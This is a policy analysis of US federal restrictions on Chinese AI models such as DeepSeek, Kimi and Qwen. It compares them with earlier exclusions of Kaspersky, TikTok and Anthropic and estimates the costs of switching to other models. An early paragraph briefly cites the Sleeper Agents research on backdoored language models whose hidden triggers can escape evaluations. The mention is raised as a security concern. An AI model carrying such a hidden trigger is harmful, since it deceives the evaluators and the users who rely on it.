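A company choosing a model considers the risk to itself, but supporters of wider limits are more concerned about the risk when thousands of companies choose the same one. If a flaw in a popular model affected hospitals, banks and water utilities in the same week, the harm could be much greater than any of them had planned for. This is a good reason for a government to consider restrictions even if each company has made a sensible choice.

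On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models that makes many of these arguments. It finds that American businesses already use the models widely and that much of this use is hard to track, so officials might not know whom to warn about a flaw. It also finds that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave, and *Sleeper Agents* showed that they can miss behavior set off by a hidden trigger.

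The chairmen compare the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small rural phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. By the time the federal government acted, the equipment was deeply embedded in their networks and expensive to remove. The comparison is fair for companies whose products depend on a retrained Chinese model, but much weaker for those that can switch models using software that routes requests between them.

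Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on July 29 that large defence contractors use Cursor, a coding tool with an agent built on Kimi, to write software for the Pentagon (Cotton, 2026). A ban on DeepSeek alone does not cover this. Cotton proposed extending the existing bans to more Chinese models and barring contractors across the government from using them. He also wanted to send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives", so he hoped to affect the market beyond the government's own systems.

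In July, British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3's hacking abilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, Axios reported. This is some evidence against the more urgent fear that the model will help attackers, but companies can learn little from it about hidden flaws in the model itself. A ban on American users would also do little to stop attackers, who can download the weights wherever they live.

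### The case against a ban

The Little Tech Association, a new lobbying group for start-ups, sent the July letter, which was signed by 179 founders and companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator. One member of the group, Suhail Doshi, told reporters that a ban would make hundreds of companies "instantly die". That is a guess from someone with an interest in the outcome, and many start-ups would presumably switch models or raise prices first. But the general worry is reasonable for companies whose main expense is AI.

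Much larger companies also objected. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories to a July 24 letter supporting open weights, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Signing was a notable change for OpenAI, which had formally proposed banning some Chinese models in March 2025. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that the signatories' motives were entirely public-spirited. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people need to run open models.

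Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban, calling it protectionist and ineffective, but he disputed the letter's claim that wide access to models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He preferred limits on chip exports and distillation.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had set out the fullest version of the argument in 2025. It made two main points:

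1. Foreign competition and foreign research improve American models. For example, the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on certain benchmarks.
2. Different models will find different security flaws, so American defenders who can't use Chinese models will miss some of them.

The first point seems stronger. American researchers learned a lot from R1, although they could learn much of it from DeepSeek's papers even if businesses were barred from using the model. An exception for security research, like the one in the China FIREWALL Act, would address part of the second point.

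These objections make a ban on private use less likely, because an administration that wanted one would face opposition from most of the American technology industry. They are less likely to prevent procurement rules. Cato accepts that sensitive federal data should stay away from Chinese AI, and the Little Tech Association's director asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". Both could probably accept something like the DHS order. The objections are therefore less reassuring for federal contractors than for companies with no federal customers.

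### Since the order became public

The Commerce Department does not seem to have gone on to add DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot to the Entity List by early December. There also does not seem to be a DHS order against Qwen or Kimi, or a rule for American companies that host Chinese models.

The government has concentrated on restricting Chinese developers' access to chips. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on sales of AI chips to data centres abroad (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). It does not require any action from an American company that runs Qwen on American servers.

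A company that uses Chinese models could still feel the effects of US restrictions in a year or two. American developers are also making distillation harder, which means making it harder to train other models on their models' answers. Zhou reports that Anthropic says its new defences cut the reasoning text that distillers could extract by 90 to 99%. If Chinese developers depend on American chips and answers as much as US officials believe, their future models may improve more slowly, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* argues. A buyer might then choose an American model because it expects better upgrades, even if it isn't worried about a ban.

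The House committee's recommendations, which have no legal force, include an American open-weight alternative, better tracking of which models companies run, and penalties for illicit distillation. The committee also found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want, which makes a ban on Chinese models in the near term harder to justify.

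### Why the order's own effect is hard to isolate

Suppose again that a company should give up a Chinese model once its managers put the chance of a ban above 40%. At the start of 2026 they put it at 10%. The July discussions raise their estimate to 25%, and the September advisory raises it to 33%. The DeepSeek order raises it to 41%, so they drop the model the following week.

The order led the company to drop the model, which it would have kept had the estimate stayed at 33%. But the order accounts for only 8 of the 31 points by which the estimate rose, and without the earlier events it would not have changed the company's decision. Outside observers would blame the order, but they would have blamed the advisory if it had come last.

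The timing makes this problem worse. The China FIREWALL Act appeared less than three weeks before the DHS notice, GSA's clause took effect the same day as the notice, and the chip rule and the House report followed within five weeks. Companies that review their suppliers quarterly could have reacted to all of these at a single meeting, and their managers might not know which one persuaded them.

The order could deter some companies while official signals against a ban, such as the decision to hold off listing DeepSeek, reassure others. Total use might then barely change, which would hide the order's effect.

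Comparing companies' use of different Chinese models would help a little, because the order names only DeepSeek, while the advisory names six companies and section 1651 names at least ten. The order would be a more plausible cause than the broader measures if American companies left DeepSeek after October 19 but kept Qwen and Kimi, and a less plausible one if they left all three. Comparing federal contractors with similar companies that have no government customers would help more, because the order gives new duties only to contractors. But contractors also have the most to fear from the pending bills, so some of the difference between the two groups would reflect what they expect Congress to do.

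## What earlier federal exclusions did to private sales

Before DeepSeek, federal officials shut Kaspersky, TikTok and Anthropic out of some or all government work but left private buyers free to use them. Kaspersky's American sales then fell sharply, while TikTok gained users and Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they show that a federal exclusion can greatly reduce private sales but doesn't always.

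### Kaspersky

On September 13, 2017, DHS gave civilian agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky's products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to start removing them. In December Congress extended the ban to the whole federal government. Private businesses and households could still buy the software.

Kaspersky is an unusually clear test of whether a federal ban also reduces private sales, because it sold so little to the government. Kaspersky Lab's *Complaint* (2017), which opened its lawsuit against DHS, values all active federal licences at less than $54,000, about 0.03% of the company's annual US sales, which implies total US sales of roughly $180 million. If only the agencies had stopped buying, the company's revenue would barely have changed.

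Retailers quickly stopped selling Kaspersky software, though the directive did not require them to. Best Buy pulled it on September 8, five days before the directive, because it felt there were "too many unanswered questions", according to Fortune's *Best Buy Drops This Popular Antivirus Software Because of Russia Hacking Fears* (2017). Office Depot followed the day after the directive and planned to switch customers' computers to McAfee, a rival product, as iTWire's *Office Depot joins Best Buy in Kaspersky ban* (2017) reports. In October, Staples removed Kaspersky from its website and more than 1,200 stores, according to The Washington Times (2017). Twitter also stopped taking the company's advertisements, according to Gray's *Twitter Bans Ads from Russian Computer Security Company Kaspersky Lab* (2018).

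The most detailed sales figures come from Kaspersky Lab's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Application for Preliminary Injunction* (2018), in which the company asked a court to suspend the directive. The figures measure bookings, the value of the orders a company takes.

| US bookings, compared with a year earlier | July–September 2017 | October–December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −37% | −61% |
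| Business customers | −33% | −45% |

The share of business customers who renewed their licences also fell by 23 percentage points in the second half of the year. Several large potential customers cancelled purchases already under way, often while telling Kaspersky that its product was the best for their needs. These cancellations are some of the best evidence of spillover in any of the three cases, because the buyers wanted the product and gave the DHS action as their reason for not buying it.

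The company also reported that refunds to US customers cost it $237,000 from September to December, up from $10,000 a year earlier. That was still only about 0.1% of a year's US sales.

### How much of the fall was due to the directive

Kaspersky's retail bookings were probably falling before the DHS directive, although the company blamed the directive and retailers' reaction to it for the whole 37% drop from July to September. Only 18 of the quarter's 92 days remained when DHS acted. If sales normally came in evenly, even a complete stop from that day would have cut the total by about 20%, so bookings before the directive must already have been down by at least a fifth. Retailers may place unusually large orders in September, which would weaken this calculation, but Best Buy's early exit also suggests that the decline began before the directive.

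Buyers had other reasons to worry. In May 2017, six intelligence chiefs told senators they wouldn't be comfortable using Kaspersky software on their own computers. GSA removed Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors in July. The FBI was also pressing private companies to stop using Kaspersky (Stone, *Kaspersky sales in North America fell by 25 percent in 2018*). In October, a week before Staples acted, the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had used the software to find and steal secret files from a home computer.

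Officials did want the directive to influence the public. When asked that October how consumers should learn about the risk, DHS official Christopher Krebs called the directive "a fairly strong signal".

The company's annual results look much less dramatic than its court filing. North American sales fell 8% in 2017, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard. Kaspersky Lab (2019) reported a further 25% fall in 2018, while its worldwide revenue grew slightly. If the company measured both years the same way, North American sales in 2018 were about 31% below their 2016 level.

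Kaspersky needed to convince a judge that it was suffering serious harm, so it picked the parts of its business that had suffered most, while it wanted to look healthy in its annual results. I would put more weight on the annual figures because they cover all its sales, but they still show a large drop. An 8% fall on $180 million is about $14 million, more than 250 times the value of the federal licences.

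The larger fall came in the second year, perhaps partly because customers with a paid licence have little reason to decide whether to stay until it expires. A company that pays DeepSeek by the token can leave at any time, but one with a yearly software contract may not act on the October 2026 news until well into 2027.

### The lawsuits and the 2024 sales ban

Kaspersky sued over the directive and later over the act of Congress. In May 2018 a federal judge dismissed both cases in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018). She held that Congress had dealt with a security risk rather than punished the company, and that the act had merely closed off "one small source of revenue for a large multinational corporation". Cancelling the directive wouldn't have helped Kaspersky, because the act would still have kept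 it out of government and damaged its reputation. An appeals court upheld the dismissals that November, according to Justia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018).

The judge never decided whether DHS had good evidence, so private buyers learned nothing from the case about whether the software was safe. DeepSeek could sue too, but a lawsuit probably wouldn't settle whether its models are safe.

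Private buyers remained free to use Kaspersky for almost seven years after the 2017 directive. On June 20, 2024, the Commerce Department barred the company from supplying its antivirus and cybersecurity products in the United States or to Americans elsewhere, as announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). The department used its powers over domestic supply chains, which officials also considered using against Chinese open models in 2025. Fortune's *Cybersecurity giant Kaspersky to shutter all US operations* (2024) reports that Kaspersky decided the following month to close its American business. The 2017 directive had therefore hurt that business badly but had not ended it.

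### TikTok

Congress banned TikTok from federal devices in December 2022, and a procurement rule extended the ban to contractors in June 2023. The rule covers equipment used for a federal contract, including an employee's own phone if she does contract work on it.

Americans kept using TikTok, which reported 150 million monthly US users in March 2023 and 170 million in early 2024. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults who used it rose from 21% in 2021 to 33% in 2023 and 37% in 2025. Advertisers stayed too. The Financial Times reported that TikTok's US revenue reached a record $16 billion in 2023.

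The device ban did so little because people could keep TikTok on phones they didn't use for work. When public universities in Texas blocked the app on campus networks, students could switch to mobile data. Users also had a reason to stay, since they would have lost the people they followed and their own audience by moving to a rival app.

These figures are weak evidence of whether companies barred TikTok from work phones, since a company could easily have done so and kept buying advertisements on the app. Some companies acted long before Congress did, including Wells Fargo, which told staff to remove TikTok from company phones in 2020. There doesn't seem to be a good count of how many others followed after the federal ban.

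In April 2024, 16 months after the device ban, Congress passed a much wider law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to the US market. The app went offline briefly in January 2025, and then President Trump postponed enforcement. TikTok's case shows how quickly a narrow ban can lead to a broad one, but it is a poor guide to how businesses choose software.

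### Anthropic

Anthropic is a closer match in one way, since companies buy its Claude models for the same kinds of work as DeepSeek's. But the dispute was very different, because Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use.

On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

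Hegseth's statement went well beyond the law. Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explained that the available powers covered contractors' government work, not their ordinary commercial use. The firm still advised contractors to list their purely commercial uses of Claude until the government clarified its position. Such cautious advice can spread a ban's effect, although listing uses falls far short of cancelling subscriptions.

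Contractors mostly separated their government work from their other work. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Defense Department, and Google and Amazon also kept selling it for non-defence work. Large cloud companies can separate their work this way fairly cheaply, and could do the same with DeepSeek.

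Anthropic's reported annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) meanwhile rose from about $14 billion in February to more than $30 billion in early April. The number of business customers spending over $1 million a year grew from 500 to more than 1,000 in the same period.

The exclusion may still have cost Anthropic sales, because demand for AI coding tools was booming and the company might have grown even faster without the dispute. Its executives told a court in March that more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with concerns, and that it could lose billions of dollars of 2026 revenue. Anthropic was asking the court for help, so, like Kaspersky in 2018, it had an incentive to stress the harm. The April figures also came less than six weeks after the order, too soon to reflect every corporate purchasing review.

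*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still warning in its share-sale prospectus that it could lose revenue and customers. The prospectus lists the Pentagon dispute alongside catastrophic risks to humanity, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A prospectus has to mention almost anything that could go wrong, so the warning isn't evidence that customers left.

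The Pentagon relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in one case, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. In September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case, which concerned FASCSA, the law behind the DeepSeek order. Lin's ruling remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the FASCSA case. On November 20 Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

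CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, explains that the majority did not require a bad motive for a company to count as a supply-chain risk. An openly stated contract restriction was enough. The association worries about what this means for contractors, but the ruling also changes what a private buyer can infer from an exclusion. If the government can exclude a supplier over a disagreement about contract terms, the exclusion alone is weak evidence about whether the product is safe, and a buyer has to look at the reasons for it.

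### What made the difference

| Feature | Kaspersky (sales fell) | TikTok (use grew) | Anthropic (sales grew) | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitutes | Many | Few | Several | Several |
| Visible to customers | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | The app is; a model inside a product usually isn't |
| Legal reach into contractors' work | Federal systems they ran | Devices used for federal contracts | Defence work, though officials claimed more | Federal contract work |
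| Official reason matters to private buyers | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes for DeepSeek's own service, less for self-hosting |
| Wider ban later | After almost 7 years | After 16 months | No | Not so far |

**Substitutes** make it easier for customers to leave an excluded product, but don't ensure that they will. Kaspersky customers could install another antivirus program in an afternoon, while TikTok users had no equivalent service. Claude also had strong rivals, yet its customers mostly stayed. Companies could replace DeepSeek for many tasks, but whether they want to depends on other factors.

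The official reason for each exclusion probably explains more of the difference in private sales between Kaspersky and Anthropic. Antivirus software can read nearly every file on a computer, so a warning about Russian access was as relevant to private customers as to federal agencies. The Pentagon's complaint about Claude gave private customers nothing to fear. A warning like the one about Kaspersky would also be relevant to private users of DeepSeek's hosted service, but mostly not to those running a copy of the model on an American server. But TikTok shows that people will ignore even a relevant warning if they like a product enough and nobody at work has to approve it.

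Kaspersky faced public pressure that most companies using DeepSeek won't, because its name was on boxes in Best Buy. A shopper who had seen the news could ask why the store still sold them. Three retailers then stopped selling the software, which took the choice away from millions of shoppers and may be why retail bookings fell further than business bookings. DeepSeek's app is easy to recognise, but an insurer's policyholders can't tell which model summarised their claim letters, so they won't complain about it. A model inside another company's product normally comes to light only if a customer's purchasing department asks.

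How broadly a federal ban applies doesn't predict the wider market's reaction very well. The TikTok rule applied even to employees' own phones, yet use of the app grew. Kaspersky's sales fell even though the 2017 directive covered only Kaspersky-branded products, not its code inside other companies' software. The DeepSeek order also covers third-party products, so more software vendors have to investigate whether theirs use DeepSeek. It is narrower than the Huawei rules in Section 889, which can apply to business unrelated to a contractor's federal work. I expect the DeepSeek order's scope to matter a great deal for vendors with federal customers and very little for anyone else.

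A company also has to guess whether a wider ban will follow. If the gap between the federal ban and a general one were as long as Kaspersky's, a general ban on DeepSeek would come in about April 2033, when probably nobody will still be running a 2026 model. If the gap were as long as TikTok's, the ban would come in November 2027, midway through the life of a product launched now. Two examples are far too few for a forecast, but they show why one company could reasonably ignore the risk while another, whose product would take a year to rebuild, could reasonably take it seriously.

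DeepSeek's own app and API look fairly similar to Kaspersky in these respects, and I expect cautious businesses to avoid them, as many already did in early 2025. Kaspersky's bookings seem to have dropped before the directive for much the same reason, so part of any spillover against DeepSeek may have happened long before October 2026.

### Why open weights are different

The comparison with Kaspersky does not hold for companies that run DeepSeek's weights themselves or use an American host. Antivirus software needs constant updates from its maker because criminals write new malware every day, so customers who distrusted Kaspersky could not keep using its product without relying on the company. A company that has downloaded a DeepSeek model can keep using it without any further dealings with DeepSeek.

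Open weights also make sales a bad measure of spillover. If a company that pays DeepSeek $100,000 a year for its API reads about the order and moves to the same model on an American inference provider's servers, DeepSeek loses that revenue, but the company uses its model as much as before. If a second company has been hosting the weights itself and replaces them with an American model, DeepSeek's revenue doesn't change, even though that company has given up a Chinese model. Looking for a fall in sales like Kaspersky's would count the first company and miss the second.

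The big American cloud companies and inference providers could still drop DeepSeek, as Best Buy and Staples stopped selling Kaspersky software in 2017. If they all did, a start-up without its own engineers and chips would find it much harder to use the model, but a large company could still host the weights itself.

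## What Chinese open models save and what could replace them

A company that the order doesn't bind can keep using DeepSeek, and its choice will depend partly on how much money that saves. The savings vary a lot between Chinese models. DeepSeek's latest model costs a small fraction of what leading American models cost, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs at least twice as much per token as Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on December 1.

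### Why American companies choose them

Most companies that explain why they use Chinese models mention money first. DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang said in July that a Moonshot model was "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", Fortune (2026) reports. Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky explained the company's reliance on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025 by calling it "fast and cheap", according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

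Cheap models are also good enough for a lot of office work. Sorting receipts, for example, doesn't require a model that can prove theorems. Eugene Cheah, whose San Francisco company Featherless sells access to about 30,000 models, told NPR that choosing a model is like choosing between a Ferrari and a Honda.

Some companies want to change the model. Cursor, for example, used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. Developers of closed models also offer some further training, but customers can't run the resulting model elsewhere.

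Having the weights also protects a company from changes it didn't ask for. When DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash on September 10, it announced that from September 14 it would answer requests for its larger V4 Pro model with V4.1 Flash instead. Customers of DeepSeek's API who had done their testing on V4 Pro were switched to a different model, while a company that ran the V4 Pro weights itself could keep using that model.

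Finally, companies want to control their data, which they can do by running the weights themselves or paying an American host. Gupta (2026) writes in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that businesses accept the higher cost of self-hosting to get this control. But control of data and freedom to modify are reasons to choose any open-weight model. Only price and quality favour the Chinese models, so a good American open model could replace them.

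Much lower prices aren't enough to persuade some companies to use Chinese models. Jon Gordner, who runs the software start-up Comment.io, told NPR that a cheaper model isn't worth it if his team spends two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes. He also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were selling subscriptions at a large discount to attract customers, and that he would start evaluating Chinese and open-source models when the discounts ended.

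### Lindy.ai's move to DeepSeek

The best-documented switch is by Lindy.ai, whose AI assistant writes emails, manages calendars and prepares users for meetings. In June 2026 its founder, Flo Crivello, announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4. He told NPR that the model was "just 10x cheaper" and had saved the company millions of dollars.

Lindy's engineering blog gives a more careful account. In *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, Škvorc writes that the company moved most of its traffic from Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini to V4 Flash, a smaller model in the V4 family. Costs fell by about 90% on that traffic. Users can still choose Sonnet, and Lindy can still send harder work to it, so the total AI bill fell by less than 90%. If the traffic that moved had accounted for 80% of spending, for example, the total would have fallen by 72%.

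The switch took a lot of work. Lindy's engineers replayed real tasks through several models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. They had already learned not to rely on such tests alone, because Kimi K2.5 had passed them and then failed with a small group of real users, one of whom felt that the assistant had had brain surgery overnight.

The engineers also found that the same model's scores varied with the inference provider. Škvorc's best guess is that some providers compressed the weights or had faults in their software. After choosing DeepSeek, the team adjusted the prompts until the test scores roughly matched those of the old models. It then gave DeepSeek to employees and a small share of users, and gradually increased that share while checking that customers kept using the product. Škvorc recommends collecting at least a few weeks of data on customers'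 continued use.

He doesn't say what all this cost. A company that leaves DeepSeek because of the order would have to do much of the same work in reverse, even if the new model were free.

Lindy pays a provider called Atlas Cloud to run the model, so its customers' emails don't go to China. The Decoder reports that Atlas Cloud is an American company and runs the model in the United States. Crivello also said he would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices, so an American developer with a good enough model at a price similar to DeepSeek's could probably win Lindy back without action by DHS.

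### Current prices

Developers charge separately for input, the text that a model reads, and output, the text that it writes. These are list prices for a million tokens of each:

| Model | Weights | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | Open | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| Amazon Ergo, on Amazon's cloud | Open | $1 | $3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2 | $10 |
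| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 | $20 |

DeepSeek doubles its prices at peak hours, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). The prices for Kimi and the two closed models come from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) and were current in October. The Ergo price comes from *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price list covering nine providers.

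Chinese models aren't necessarily cheap. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol when Moonshot released it. DeepSeek is still very cheap, but its price on other companies' services can change quickly. On the router OpenRouter, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash fell to $0.03 for input and $0.20 for output on November 24 and was back at $0.15 and $0.60 two days later, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026).

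Token prices are only a rough guide to cost, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. In a Korean article published in October, Song (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed a standard set of test tasks for $2.11 each. Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much per task, although its tokens were only twice the price. Kimi was also slower and gave longer answers.

Small closed models can be nearly as cheap as DeepSeek's. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* compares the July 31 version of V4 Flash with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which had almost the same test score. DeepSeek's model cost $0.03 per task and OpenAI's $0.05. A company that only wanted a cheap hosted model and didn't need the weights could probably have switched from DeepSeek then for about two cents more per task.

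### How good the models are

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its Intelligence Index in October. Willison reports that this was two points more than GPT-6 Astra and three fewer than Opus 5.5. By early December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap grew because American developers had released stronger models and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests.

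Artificial Analysis also has a Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used it to measure how many days open models trail closed ones. For each open model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and Ergo had 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier.

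On this measure, a company that replaces Kimi with Ergo gets a model about three months behind. Many users would hardly notice the difference, but those whose products depend on the hardest tasks might.

DeepSeek's models are further behind. The August version of V4 Pro scores 23 on the current Intelligence Index, the median for comparable open models, according to Artificial Analysis' page on DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash is better than V4 Pro, which may well be true, but Franzen reports that early outside evidence pointed to good value for money, not a clear lead in quality. Companies mostly choose DeepSeek because it is cheap, so a competitor doesn't need exceptional quality to replace it.

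Some Chinese developers keep their best models closed. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights. American companies can't download the model or choose an independent host for it, so they can't address data concerns in the usual way, by running it on an American server, unless Alibaba arranges it. They can still download Alibaba's earlier open Qwen models, but those will fall behind if Alibaba's best work stays closed.

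### Open models from outside China

Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with most of its open-weight rivals when it announced the model. The table shows two of the tests. AI SWE is Amazon's own test and uses programming tasks from its businesses that it kept out of Ergo's training data. AutomationBench-AA tests whether a model can carry out work in business software, and its scores come from an independent leaderboard.

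| Model | Developer | AI SWE | AutomationBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 65.4 | 70.0 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 51.3 | 45.6 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 39.4 | 57.8 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 28.1 | 49.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 58.6 | 73.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.AI, China | 44.3 | 62.2 |
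| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 85.3 | 69.5 |

Ergo is the strongest replacement. It beats Kimi on the test Amazon designed but loses narrowly on the independent one. I trust the independent result more because Amazon chose the tasks for the other test. Ergo is clearly weaker at scientific work, scoring 21.3 on one public test, compared with 35.7 for Kimi and 61.2 for Opus 5.5.

Amazon left DeepSeek and Qwen out of the comparison, which is unfortunate because DeepSeek is the developer the order names. Ergo is only a few days old, and Lindy's experience with Kimi K2.5 is a good reason not to judge a model by its test scores alone. Ergo's licence has trade-offs, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), so a company that wants to retrain the model should read the terms first.

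In late October, Mistral released the weights of **Large 4**, which has about a trillion parameters. It is a reasonable choice for office automation, but GLM 5.3 beats it on both tests in the table. **Inkling 2 Small** does better at programming. EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Small came only four points behind Ergo's 1,108 on a separate ranking of models as agents, and that it was stronger in general chat.

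Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra fails almost every task on both tests, but on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work such as writing reports, Amazon measured 78.7 for Nemotron, 86.2 for Ergo and 89.0 for Kimi. Most of the other models scored between 82 and 91. A company therefore has many possible replacements for simple work, but perhaps two or three for difficult programming.

OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Amazon didn't include them. The larger one can run on a single high-end Nvidia chip, so it may still suit a company that wants to keep simple work on its own machines.

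Amazon's release of Ergo weakens the House Homeland Security Committee's November finding that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the spending-management company Ramp, had told NPR in July that he was "bearish" about Chinese models in the United States because he expected American developers to respond with lower prices or good open models of their own.

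### A bill for 10 billion tokens a month

Suppose a company uses 10 billion tokens a month, nine billion for input and one billion for output. That is about 40 times as many as the Ohio insurer uses for its claim letters. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, the input costs $1,350 (9,000 million tokens × $0.15 per million) and the output costs $600 (1,000 million tokens × $0.60 per million), for a total of $1,950 a month.

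The company also has to retest its product and change its prompts whenever it switches models. If two engineers who each cost $240,000 a year spend six weeks on this, their time costs about $55,000. Including the tokens used in testing, a reasonable guess for the total is $60,000.

| Model | Per month | Per year | First year, including the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,950 | $23,400 | $83,400 |
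| Ergo | $12,000 | $144,000 | $204,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $28,000 | $336,000 | $396,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $56,000 | $672,000 | $732,000 |

A company that already uses DeepSeek and moves to Ergo pays $180,600 more in the first year and $120,600 more each year after that. That would hurt a start-up with ten employees but wouldn't matter much to a large insurer. Moving to Opus 5.5 would cost almost $650,000 more a year, not counting the cost of switching. Before Ergo, fewer companies had a good option between DeepSeek and Opus 5.5.

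These sums leave out discounts for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed and doesn't have to process again from scratch. The discounts save a lot of money when an agent keeps rereading the same files. If 80% of the input were cached, the monthly bill would be about $890 with DeepSeek and $5,000 with Ergo. Both bills would be less than half what they are without caching, but Ergo would still cost between five and six times as much as DeepSeek.

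The table probably overstates what a company would save by switching from Kimi to Ergo. It implies a saving of $16,000 a month, which would pay for the switch in less than four months. But Amazon found that Ergo cost only about 10% less per task on AI SWE ($1.41, against $1.58 for Kimi), presumably because it needed more tokens. At that rate, the switch would take about 21 months to pay for itself. The saving wouldn't be reason enough to switch, but a company already nervous about Chinese models could do so at very little cost.

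The cost of switching matters most for small users. The Ohio insurer would pay only about $240 a month more for Ergo than for DeepSeek at the same split of input and output, so if it were choosing its first model, even a slight worry about the order could easily outweigh the savings. But if it already had DeepSeek working, it might not want to spend tens of thousands of dollars to replace it. The order therefore seems more likely to affect companies that are still choosing a model than those that already have one.

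Ergo also weakens the case for keeping DeepSeek in a separate private version for vendors with federal customers. Under the hypothetical costs used earlier, a second version paid for itself once the Chinese model saved about $890,000 a year. A vendor would have to use about 74 billion tokens a month to save that much by choosing DeepSeek over Ergo.

### Who earns the money

The $1,950 a month goes to DeepSeek only if the company buys V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek itself. DeepSeek released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the weights commercially without paying a fee, so an American inference provider that sells it keeps the money and spends much of it on chips and electricity.

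Other companies have made a business of this. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 providers of the model in October, less than a month after its release. In its September announcement, DeepSeek invited organisations with about 2,000 AI chips and suitable storage to get in touch about running the model on a large scale.

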